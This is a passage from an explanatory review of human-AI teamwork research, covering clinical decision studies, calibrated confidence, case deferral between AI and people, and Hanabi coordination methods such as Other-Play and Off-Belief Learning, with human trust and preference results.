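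This is a strong argument for delegation over assistance, but it depends on how people behave now. Agarwal and colleagues first released the study in 2023, and it used an AI from 2019 that the radiologists knew only from written materials and fifty examples. With more practice, they might learn when its predictions add something new. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists who saw an AI's marks on the images found more cancers, although the AI also decided which examinations got a second reader.

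### Nurses and misleading predictions

An average gain can also hide losses. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is the researchers' own account of an experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who later had an emergency and low ratings to the others. They worked without AI, with an AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency, with AI annotations that marked relevant vital signs, or with both the estimate and the annotations.

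Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of more than 100% is possible because the measure is how well participants told emergencies apart from other patients. Suppose nurses without AI rate their concern at 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a difference of 3 points. A loss of 100% would mean they rated both groups the same, and a loss of 120% would mean they rated the other patients 0.6 points higher than the emergencies.

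Annotations did not protect the participants. Adding them to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

When the AI gave a misleading prediction, nurses got cases wrong that they found easy without it. The AI struggled with some of these easy cases, so its errors overlapped little with the nurses' own, and the two should have made a good team. The nurses could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and the misleading prediction seems to have changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers think the nurses were not being lazy.

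A single average could easily hide a large drop in performance on a few cases. If performance rose by 60% on nine cases out of ten and fell by 108% on the tenth, the average would still be a gain of about 43%. The researchers therefore recommend Joint Activity Testing, in which people and the AI work together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and the tester reports the results for each group separately. The study doesn't show how often an AI would be badly misleading on a real ward, and nearly all its participants were still students.

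### Why calibrated confidence often fails to help

Showing people an accurate figure for how sure the AI is may not be enough to get them to follow it when its confidence is high and rely on themselves when it is low. Nalisnick and colleagues describe two studies in which better calibration did not have this effect. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people tended to do better when the displayed confidence was skewed too high or too low. Cao and colleagues found that showing confidence helped equally whether or not it was calibrated.

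Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez offer an explanation, which Nalisnick and colleagues summarise. Calibrated confidence is correct only on average, and the person may have information that divides the cases into groups where it is badly wrong. Here are 200 invented scans:

| AI's stated chance of cancer | Radiologist's own view | Scans | Scans with cancer | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | suspicious | 50 | 35 | 70% |
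| 60% | not suspicious | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 80% | suspicious | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| 80% | not suspicious | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 scans it rates at 60% show cancer, as do 80 of the 100 it rates at 80%. But among the scans that the radiologist does not find suspicious, cancer is less common when the AI's figure is 80% than when it is 60%. This could happen if the AI mistakes old surgical scars for obvious tumours, but the radiologist knows who has had surgery. On these scans, she would be wrong to take an 80% warning more seriously than a 60% one, though any sensible person would do so.

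The remedy in this argument is to calibrate the AI within groups defined by the person's own confidence as well. It would then state 95% and 20% for the last two rows. To do this, the system needs her opinion before it advises her, and a record of cases in which she gave her opinion first.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

People also misjudge how much they know. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 Americans to judge 30 statements each as true or false. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true. The researchers explained calibration to the participants, checked that they understood it, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could also search the web.

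They were right on 73.5% of the statements, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI. When the probability was 50%, so that copying the AI would have been no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time.

Unlike the radiologists, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight, the participants gave the AI's figures about the right weight. Their main mistake was to trust their own evidence too much. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. They also made less effort when the AI gave a confident rating, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%.

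From these results, the researchers predicted how accurate other ways of dividing the work would be:

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.8% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 75.1% |

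They then ran a second experiment with new participants, testing the four arrangements that involve people and a simpler version of the advice. Every result was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. Advice improved results by about six points when people had to decide every case, but by almost nothing once the AI handled the cases it was confident about. The complementarity here came almost entirely from dividing the cases, as in deferral, rather than from people using advice.

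The gain may not last. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

### Which help to give on the hard cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) combined the same kind of division with different forms of advice. They were interested in what they call amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems that may be more capable than the people themselves. They used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to users. A specially trained AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most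 common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual online workers were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote among the workers who checked each sentence was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority. Handing these sentences to the workers produced about 30 more correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either the AI or the workers achieved alone.

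The workers might do better still with some of the AI's findings, even though the AI was worse than they were on these sentences. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help with separate groups of about 72 people each. Splitting the results by whether the AI's verdict was right exposes over-reliance and under-reliance:

| Help shown | Workers' accuracy when the AI was right | Workers' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
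|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than with no help |
| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | no significant change | no significant change |

Fuller help persuaded people more. Showing the AI's verdict with only its confidence also caused over-reliance, while showing the verdict alone had no clear harmful effect. The opposing cases neither helped nor did harm, possibly because people skipped such long texts. Only search results with quotations helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. They gave people what the AI had found but left them to reach their own conclusion.

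The researchers then collected more ratings with this form of help and again took a majority vote. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of this gain probably came from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new sentences. The team also uses a panel of several people, which costs more than a single checker.

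A later round confirmed that practice mattered. Individual workers without help were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Dividing the sentences between the workers and the AI by the AI's confidence still beat either alone, reaching 90.3% even when the workers had no help. But search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing workers the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together now made them less accurate overall. Beginners may need different help as they learn, which a single-session experiment would not show.

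## Conventions in Hanabi and agents trained without people

A person with an AI adviser only has to decide whether to believe its stated answer. When two partners take turns acting, each also has to work out why the other made a particular move. People often do this with conventions, which are shared rules for inferring more from a move or message than its literal meaning. The card game Hanabi is useful for studying conventions because its rules forbid almost all other communication.

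### How a turn works

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players work together to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. They score a point for every card on the stacks, so a perfect score is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so she sees her partner's cards but not her own. The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives. On her turn, a player must do one of three things:

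- **Give a hint.** She spends a token, names one colour or one number, and points to all of her partner's cards that match it.
- **Discard a card.** The team gets a token back, and she draws a new card.
- **Play a card.** If it is the next card for its colour, she adds it to the stack. If not, she discards it and the team loses a life. Either way, she draws a new card.

Playing a 5 also returns a token. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and each player has had one last turn. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

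Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that players can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell each other both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they need to play, so good players use some hints to convey more than the colour or number named.

Suppose Anna and Ben have just started a game, and Ben's second card is a red 1. It is his only red card, and Anna has none. She points to it and says "red". Ben learns only that this card is red and that his other four are not. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so the chance that he can play it is 30%. Based on the hint alone, he should not play it. But if they share the convention that a colour hint means "play this card", he plays it at once, and Anna has used one hint token instead of the two she would need to tell him both the colour and the number. Under another convention, a colour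 hint might mean "keep this card for later". Either convention can work, as long as both players use the same one.

### Playing with copies and playing with strangers

Researchers usually train Hanabi agents through self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. This tends to produce private conventions. Early in training, both copies act almost at random, but one may happen to play its second card slightly more often after a yellow hint. The other copy then earns a little more reward by hinting yellow when that card is playable, which in turn increases the reward for playing it after a yellow hint. After millions of games, "yellow" may mean "play your second card". In another training run, "yellow" may by chance come to mean something else.

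Bard and colleagues found codes of this kind. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was probably safe to discard. Another used different colours to show which card to play. Each code works well when the agent plays with a copy of itself, but badly with any other partner.

Researchers detect private conventions with cross-play, which pairs an agent with partners it did not train with. If agents score much lower in cross-play than in self-play, they probably depend on conventions that their new partners do not share. The aim of zero-shot coordination is to train agents separately so that they cooperate well the first time they play together.

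Cross-play partners often come from the same program, run again with different random numbers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this is a fair test of agents that different engineers might build. They varied the technical details of a training program and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, so pairing agents from the same program seems reasonable. However, the researchers tested only one training method, and they used Yokai rather than Hanabi.

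### Near-perfect scores that did not carry over

By 2019, the best learned agents were already close to a perfect score in self-play, where an agent plays with copies of itself. Bard and colleagues reported that an agent called BAD averaged 23.92 points in the two-player game. When they paired separately trained agents that each scored 20 or more in self-play, some scored almost zero with every new partner. A year later, agents trained with a method called SAD averaged 23.97 points in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play, where separately trained agents play together.

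Scores from different studies are hard to compare because researchers measured them under different conditions. Some count a failed game as zero, while others let the team keep its points. This matters a lot when many games fail. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) scored the same 2,040 games, in which people played with AI agents, both ways. The average was 7.2 with failed games counted as zero and 12.1 with points kept.

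The studies also differ in the partners they used. The SAD agents in the cross-play test had different network designs, which made them less alike than agents that differ only in their random seeds. The human partners ranged from board game club members to players who had learned a published system of conventions.

### Other-Play: training with a relabelled partner

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a way to remove the benefit of private codes. They illustrate the problem with ten levers, nine worth 1 point and one worth 0.9. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking. If they pull the same lever, they earn its points. Otherwise, they earn nothing.

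Self-play settles on one of the nine levers, say the fourth, because a pair of copies can then score 1 point every time. A separately trained pair may settle on the seventh. Strangers who each choose one of the nine at random will match only one time in nine, and so average 0.11 points. They would do better to pull the lever worth 0.9 points, because it is the only one that stands out.

Let J be the expected score, and let π₁ and π₂ be the policies of the first and second player. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises

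J(π₁, π₂).

Other-Play instead maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ.

A relabelling swaps names that make no difference to the game. In the lever game, it shuffles the nine equal levers, so a partner who meant to pull the fourth lever may pull any of the nine. The lever with a reward of 0.9 stays the same under every relabelling, so agents trained with Other-Play choose it.

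In Hanabi, the interchangeable labels are the five colours, which can be rearranged in 120 ways (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). During training, each agent sees its own randomly recoloured version of the game. If one agent hints "yellow" to mean "play your second card", its partner may see the hint as "blue" in one game and "white" in the next, so a code that gives each colour its own meaning becomes useless. The hint still identifies the same cards, because the recolouring also applies to the cards and the stacks. A hint that a card has the same colour as the tallest stack is therefore equally useful in every version.

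The table shows average scores from 12 agents of each kind. The "extra task" required the agent to predict whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard or neither, which encouraged it to use literal information.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

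Other-Play barely lowered self-play scores and greatly improved cross-play. The extra task improved cross-play slightly more than Other-Play did, so part of the 22.07 cross-play score comes from that task, which does not involve relabelling.

Some private codes also survive. A team can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", as one of the Other-Play agents did, because recolouring does not affect this rule. Codes based on numbers survive too, since a 1 and a 5 are not interchangeable. Another drawback, which Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, is that the engineer has to know in advance which labels are interchangeable. This is easy in a card game but may be hard elsewhere.

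Forkel and colleagues also found that ordinary self-play can produce Hanabi agents that do better in cross-play than those from all the earlier specialised methods, if training includes a large enough bonus for keeping the agent's choices varied. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action. The private codes of earlier agents were therefore partly a result of how researchers had set up self-play. The bonus is not a general solution, though, because in Yokai a bonus large enough to make all the training runs agree produced very poor players.

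### Other-Play agents with people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, without any information about either. For each shuffled deck, one person played with the first agent and another with the second, so neither agent had luckier cards.

| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
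|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games that ended with all lives lost | 45% | 85% |

The Other-Play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), although the sample is small. Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points after a failed game. The published rules score such games as zero, which would have lowered the averages to at most 13.75 and 3.75.

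The self-play agent in this test averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random numbers, but this was evidently not enough for it to play well with people. The Other-Play agent also did much worse with people than Other-Play agents did with one another, so its training had removed only some of the obstacles to playing with people.

The experiment doesn't show whether these teams were complementary. Nobody can play Hanabi alone, so the nearest comparison would be with two people playing together, and no pair of people played these decks.

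### Off-Belief Learning: reading past moves literally

Other-Play removes codes that depend on interchangeable labels. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, tried to control every kind of convention. Their agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed policy, π₀, had made them. It still assumes that both players will act well from now on, according to the new policy it is learning, π₁. The value of an action is therefore

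the average of (immediate reward + later rewards under π₁),

taken over the hidden cards that would be likely if π₀ had made all the past moves.

At the first level, π₀ acts completely at random, so the agent can infer nothing from the choice of hint and learns only what the hint literally reveals.

Hu and colleagues show the effect in a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns 0.5 points.

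Self-play agents use the lamp to signal which animal it is. In about half of the training runs, "on" comes to mean "cat", and in the others it comes to mean "dog". An agent paired with a copy of itself earns 10 points every time. When agents from different runs are paired, they lose 10 points about half the time, so their average is around zero.

If Bob is trained with Off-Belief Learning, he treats a lit lamp as the act of a random Alice, so he still considers a cat and a dog equally likely. Guessing would earn 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 points on average, so he declines to guess and gets 0.5 points. Alice can work out that using the lamp will earn them 0.5 points, while removing the wall will earn them 10 − 5 = 5, because Bob will see the animal and guess correctly. She therefore removes the wall, and any two agents trained this way earn 5 points.

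The assumption of random play must apply only to past actions. If Alice also expected Bob to act at random from now on, she would have no reason to show him the animal and would end the game for 1 point.

In Hanabi, the researchers first trained a program to guess a player's hidden hand on the assumption that π₀ had made all the past moves. The agent then trained on imaginary hands drawn from these guesses instead of the real one. Suppose the agent's copy hints "yellow" whenever the second card is playable. In the imaginary hands, that card is no more likely than usual to be playable after a yellow hint, so the agent isn't rewarded for treating the hint as a code, and the code never develops.

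Hu and colleagues prove that each π₀ leads to only one π₁, whatever random numbers the training starts from. Separately trained agents should therefore learn the same policy, at least in theory.

The second level takes the first-level policy as its π₀. First-level agents choose hints that help their partners, so a second-level agent can infer something from the choice itself. If its partner passes over a move that looks good, for example, the partner probably knows a reason against it. Each further level builds on the one before. The table also shows how the agents scored with "Clone Bot", a human proxy that learned to imitate recorded human games:

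| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The first level scored almost 21 points without conventions. Both colour and number were known for more than 60% of the cards it played. For about 28%, only the number was known, but these cards were usually safe to play whatever their colour. The higher levels added only about three points in self-play, so a team can earn most of its points from literal information if both players use it well.

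Level 4 scored almost twice as much with Clone Bot as Other-Play did. This is encouraging, but Clone Bot is a program, and Hu and colleagues did not test Off-Belief agents with people. Adding levels of interpretation did not improve scores with every partner. From level 2 to level 4, the average score rose from 18.74 to 21.78 with an agent that signalled mainly by colour, but fell from 15.99 to 14.46 with one that signalled by number. The higher levels seem to have developed their own conventions, which suited some partners better than others.

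Off-Belief Learning also has a drawback when partners could develop a convention during a game. Two people may notice after a few turns that "on" has always meant "cat" and then rely on it. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that an Off-Belief agent would ignore this evidence, because it keeps treating the earlier moves as random.

### Language models invent conventions too

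Training on an enormous amount of human writing does not ensure that different language models share the same conventions. Hayler and colleagues tested this with the cat-or-dog game. The models had information that their partner might be unfamiliar, but most pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points available for removing the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched the lamp on for "cat", but GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Each model's written reasoning justified its own choice as the usual or natural one.

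Newer or more capable models were not consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while some much smaller models almost always removed it. The models consistently removed the wall when given a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. In other games, however, the same instruction made them too cautious to form a useful convention during play.

The researchers saw similar failures in a small version of Hanabi. In a common one, the player who received a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, but the partner who gave it did not. Anna and Ben would have the same misunderstanding if Ben read "keep this card" as "play this card".

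### Measuring what hints convey

A fall in score shows that two players misunderstood each other but not how much they normally communicate beyond the literal content of their hints. Fukushima and colleagues propose a more direct measure, which they call the convention gap:

convention gap = average literal chance of failure − actual failure rate.

The literal chance of failure is the probability that a card won't fit on the stacks, given only the hints and the cards the player can see. The gap covers only cards that someone chose to play.

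Their worked example concerns a card that hints have narrowed down to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. The player drew her other cards after those hints and knows nothing about them. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. She can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in her partner's hand and the discard pile. The copies she cannot see are:

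| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | **2** | 1 |

Her card is equally likely to be any of these eight copies. The three in bold would fit, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. Suppose she plays eight such cards over many games and only two fail, rather than the five expected from the literal chance. Her failure rate is 25%, and the gap is 62.5 − 25 = 37.5 percentage points.

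Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap is zero, averaged over enough games, if three conditions hold:

- The shuffle makes every order of the deck equally likely.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what they literally reveal. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or number meets this condition.
- The player uses only the record of the game and has no other source of information, such as a chat window.

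Under these conditions, every deal that fits the record is equally likely, so the literal chance of failure is the true chance. In about two million simulated plays with partners that met the second condition, the gap was −0.01 points. If the first and third conditions hold but the gap isn't zero, the partner's choices must have carried extra information.

### Human pairs, mixed pairs and AI pairs

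The researchers applied the measure to 425 games between people on the website hanab.live and to games that Eger, Martens and Alfaro Cordoba recorded in 2017 between 228 people and three AI agents. They also simulated 4,900 games between rule-based agents and had Off-Belief agents at each of the five levels play with copies of themselves.

| Whose plays | Literal chance of failure | Actual failure rate | Gap in percentage points |
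|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based AI with rule-based AI | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-Belief, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-Belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

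People playing with other people often played cards that looked risky from the hints alone, and they were usually right. The Off-Belief agents did this more at each successive level, as their design suggests. Even the first level did it a little, although its training aims to make it read hints literally.

The figure for rule-based agents is near zero for a different reason. In about 82% of their plays, the card was certain to fit, so the literal chance of failure and the failure rate were both zero, whatever the partner did. Several of these agents deliberately hinted playable cards, so their hints did carry extra information, but their partners mostly waited to play a card until they were certain it would fit.

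The contrast between human and mixed pairs is sharper for cards that no hint had pointed to. In human pairs, 22.3% of these cards failed when played, compared with a literal chance of 68.5%. When people played such cards with an AI partner, 84.3% failed, compared with a literal chance of 72.2%. This would happen if people read meanings into the AI's moves that were not there, but the gap alone cannot establish that they did.

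### The same people with different partners

The three agents in the recorded games used hints differently. Outer gave its human partner new information about their cards, starting with playable ones. Intentional chose each hint by predicting what its partner would do with it. Full did the same, and also treated the hints it received as instructions to play or discard.

| AI partner | Literal chance of failure for people's plays | Actual failure rate | Gap in percentage points |
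|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People took about the same literal risk with each agent but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The system assigned an agent at random for each game. The difference also appeared among people who played with more than one agent. Compared with Outer, their gap was on average 16.0 points higher with Full and 18.8 points higher with Intentional. Two participants made 53% of the human plays, but the pattern remained without them.

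Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than those of the other two agents. But only 43.5% of the cards it pointed to were playable, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional. When people played a card right after a hint, the play failed 30.8% of the time with Outer and about 8% of the time with the other two. People seem to have taken a hint as a suggestion to play, so an agent that predicted this reaction was a better partner than one that gave more information.

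Full and Intentional used a simple model of how a person would react to a hint. Their programmers had written this model, and neither agent had learned from human games.

### What a gap does not prove

A gap can arise without any agreement between the partners. Fukushima and colleagues simulated a program that plays whichever card its partner has hinted. With a partner that hints playable cards, the gap reached 15.5 points, although the program follows this fixed rule without inferring what its partner meant. People might learn from experience that one partner's hints tend to point to playable cards. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to intervene, for example by swapping partners during play.

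A large gap is not a sign of good cooperation either. Full had a gap of 16.9 points on its own plays, but 15.4% of those plays failed. Intentional and Outer had gaps of zero on their own plays and almost never failed, because they waited for certainty. A gap near zero can also result from errors that cancel out. When a level 1 Off-Belief agent played with a level 5 partner, its overall gap was 0.1 points, but its gap on cards that no hint had pointed to was −19.5 points.

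With failed games counted as zero, human pairs averaged 18.5 points, simulated AI pairs 10.7 and mixed pairs 7.2. The mixed pairs did worst, the opposite of what complementarity would produce, but the comparison is loose because the three groups involved different people and different programs. Scores also don't show which partner people would choose. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Siu and others in which people preferred rule-based agents to learned ones with similar scores.

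### Which conventions people use

In a follow-up study, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), Fukushima and Puphal found that about 75% of the level 5 agent's gap came from cards it played immediately after a colour hint. Based on the literal meaning of the hints alone, 41.1% of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did. The agents had developed, without any human examples, Anna and Ben's convention that a colour hint means "play this card".

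The researchers then blocked the convention to measure its effect on the score. When they stopped level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. Many of the blocked plays took place a turn later. When they banned the agents from ever playing a card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points. The agents had not trained under either restriction, so retraining might recover some of the loss.

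People used this convention about as successfully as level 5 did, but they also used one that no level learned, which players call a finesse. A hint about one card tells the partner to play a different card, from a position they have agreed on beforehand. When people played a card that no hint had ever touched, right after a colour hint about another card, only 5.7% of the plays failed, compared with a literal chance of failure of 69.6%. Level 5 hardly ever made such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that its training may be unable to produce them, because level 5 interprets each hint as if it came from the previous level's policy, which does not use hints in this way.

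Greater skill alone does not explain why the human pairs had the larger gap, since they averaged 18.52 points and Level 5 averaged 24.16. The players on hanab.live belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so these figures describe people who had learned a common system before they met. An agent that mastered the finesse might do well with them but still confuse a beginner.

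## Score, trust and preference when people play Hanabi with AI

A Hanabi score measures how well two partners played together, but not whether the person understood the AI, trusted it or would want to play with it again. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) measured people's scores and opinions in the same games, and the two did not match.

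### SmartBot and Other-Play

Siu and colleagues compared two Hanabi agents, each of which they considered the best of its kind. The first, SmartBot, is rule-based, meaning a programmer wrote the rules it follows. It averages 23.0 points with copies of itself, but the researchers found no earlier tests of it with people or unfamiliar agents. The second, an Other-Play agent, was trained to play with unfamiliar partners, so the researchers expected people to score higher with it and like it more.

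The 29 participants began with a practice game. Each then played three games with one agent and three with the other, making 174 games in all. The researchers varied which agent came first and did not tell participants which one they were playing with. The highest-scoring participant won an extra $50.

After each game, participants rated 12 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Some concerned performance, such as "The team is playing well." Others concerned teamwork, comfort, trust, reliability and legibility, which is how clearly a partner's moves show its intentions. At the end, participants answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

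On average, participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it and found it more reliable. They also thought it was the better player and understood the game better. All seven differences were statistically significant. Participants were split only on which agent caused more mental workload.

The difference in score between the two agents could easily be due to chance (p = 0.709), so it doesn't show that SmartBot was the better player. Scores rose from the first set of three games to the second (p = 0.009), probably because people were learning.

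Participants' impressions of a game were only loosely related to its score. The correlation between the score and agreement with "This game went well" was 0.28, so the score accounted for about 8% of the variation in the answers. Ratings of how well the agent played were not significantly related to the score.

### Experts, novices and giving up

Siu and colleagues also split the participants by self-rated experience of Hanabi, calling the 19 who gave themselves a 6 or 7 experts and the other ten novices. The two groups rated SmartBot about equally, but the experts rated the Other-Play agent more than one standard deviation lower than the novices did on statements about teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, which is a large effect. The gap was somewhat smaller for "The team is playing well".

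The researchers suggest that experts work quickly by recognising familiar situations, which is hard with a partner whose moves they cannot predict. This fits what is known about conventions. An experienced player who points to a card usually expects her partner to play it and will notice when that doesn't happen, whereas a novice has fewer such expectations.

The evidence for this explanation is weak, though. Siu and colleagues point out that experience was significantly correlated with score only in games with SmartBot, which might suggest that experts could not use their knowledge with the other agent. But the two correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too close to show a real difference with so few games. The experts were also self-described, and in the main analysis they did not score significantly higher than the novices. Some of them may have blamed their partner for a poor game.

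The results for trust were less consistent than those for the other opinions. When participants compared the agents directly, they said they trusted SmartBot more. But their answers to "I do not trust the agent" after individual games did not depend significantly on the agent or on their experience. People may find it easier to compare their trust in two partners than to rate their trust in one.

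The workload ratings are also hard to interpret. A low rating can mean that a partner's moves are easy to follow, or that the player has given up on working with it. Participants' comments suggested that the Other-Play agent often caused little effort because they had stopped trying to work with it. After it ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

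### Preferring the partner with the lower score

Three participants reached 24 points with the Other-Play agent, one of them twice. All three gave the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot when asked which agent they preferred. The table shows their total scores over three games with each agent, along with those of the participant who had the highest total over all six games:

| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference |
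|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | SmartBot, strongest answer |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | SmartBot, strongest answer |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | SmartBot, strongest answer |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | SmartBot, 6 on a scale of 7 |

Participant 20 averaged 23.3 points with the partner they liked less and 11.7 with the other. These four people show that a person can clearly prefer a partner with whom they scored much worse, but not how common this was, because they are a selected group. The comparison of averages cannot establish that such preferences exist, because luck could hide a small difference in average score.

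The table doesn't explain the preference, but people may judge a partner more by particular moments, such as an ignored hint, than by the final score. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reports that strange or seemingly illogical moves damaged trust most, especially when they had no immediate benefit. One participant found the rule-based agent dumb but workable, and thought the learned agent understood the rules but did not play like part of a team.

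### The preference was not shown to be unanimous

The same MIT Lincoln Laboratory article states that all 29 participants reported a clear preference for the rule-based agent. In TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning frustrates humans in teamplay, MIT study finds*, co-author Ross Allen summed up their reaction to the other agent as "they hated it".

The research paper makes a weaker claim. For each question, Siu and colleagues tested whether the average answer differed from 4, the neutral point on a scale where 7 meant a strong preference for SmartBot. An average can differ clearly from 4 even if several people disagree. If 20 participants had answered 6, four had answered 4 and five had answered 2, the average would be 5.0. That result would be significant even after correcting for the eight questions asked, although five people would have preferred the Other-Play agent.

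These answers are invented. The paper never says that all 29 leaned towards SmartBot, though it does not rule this out. Novices rated the two agents similarly after individual games, which makes it unlikely that everyone hated the learned one.

### What the experiment can and cannot show

The study did not establish that the two agents were equally good, although some accounts suggest that they were and that people preferred the rule-based one anyway. A non-significant result may mean there is no difference, or that the experiment was too small or noisy to detect one.

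According to the published statistics, the estimated difference between the agents was 0.374 times its standard error, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 5.3 times the estimate in each direction. If the estimate was one point, for example, the data would be compatible with anything from a 6.3-point lead for one agent to a 4.3-point lead for the other. For comparison, Hu and colleagues' two agents differed by 6.6 points. To show that two agents are about equally good, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter and then run enough games to rule out a larger one. The Swedish breast-screening trial took this approach for interval cancers.

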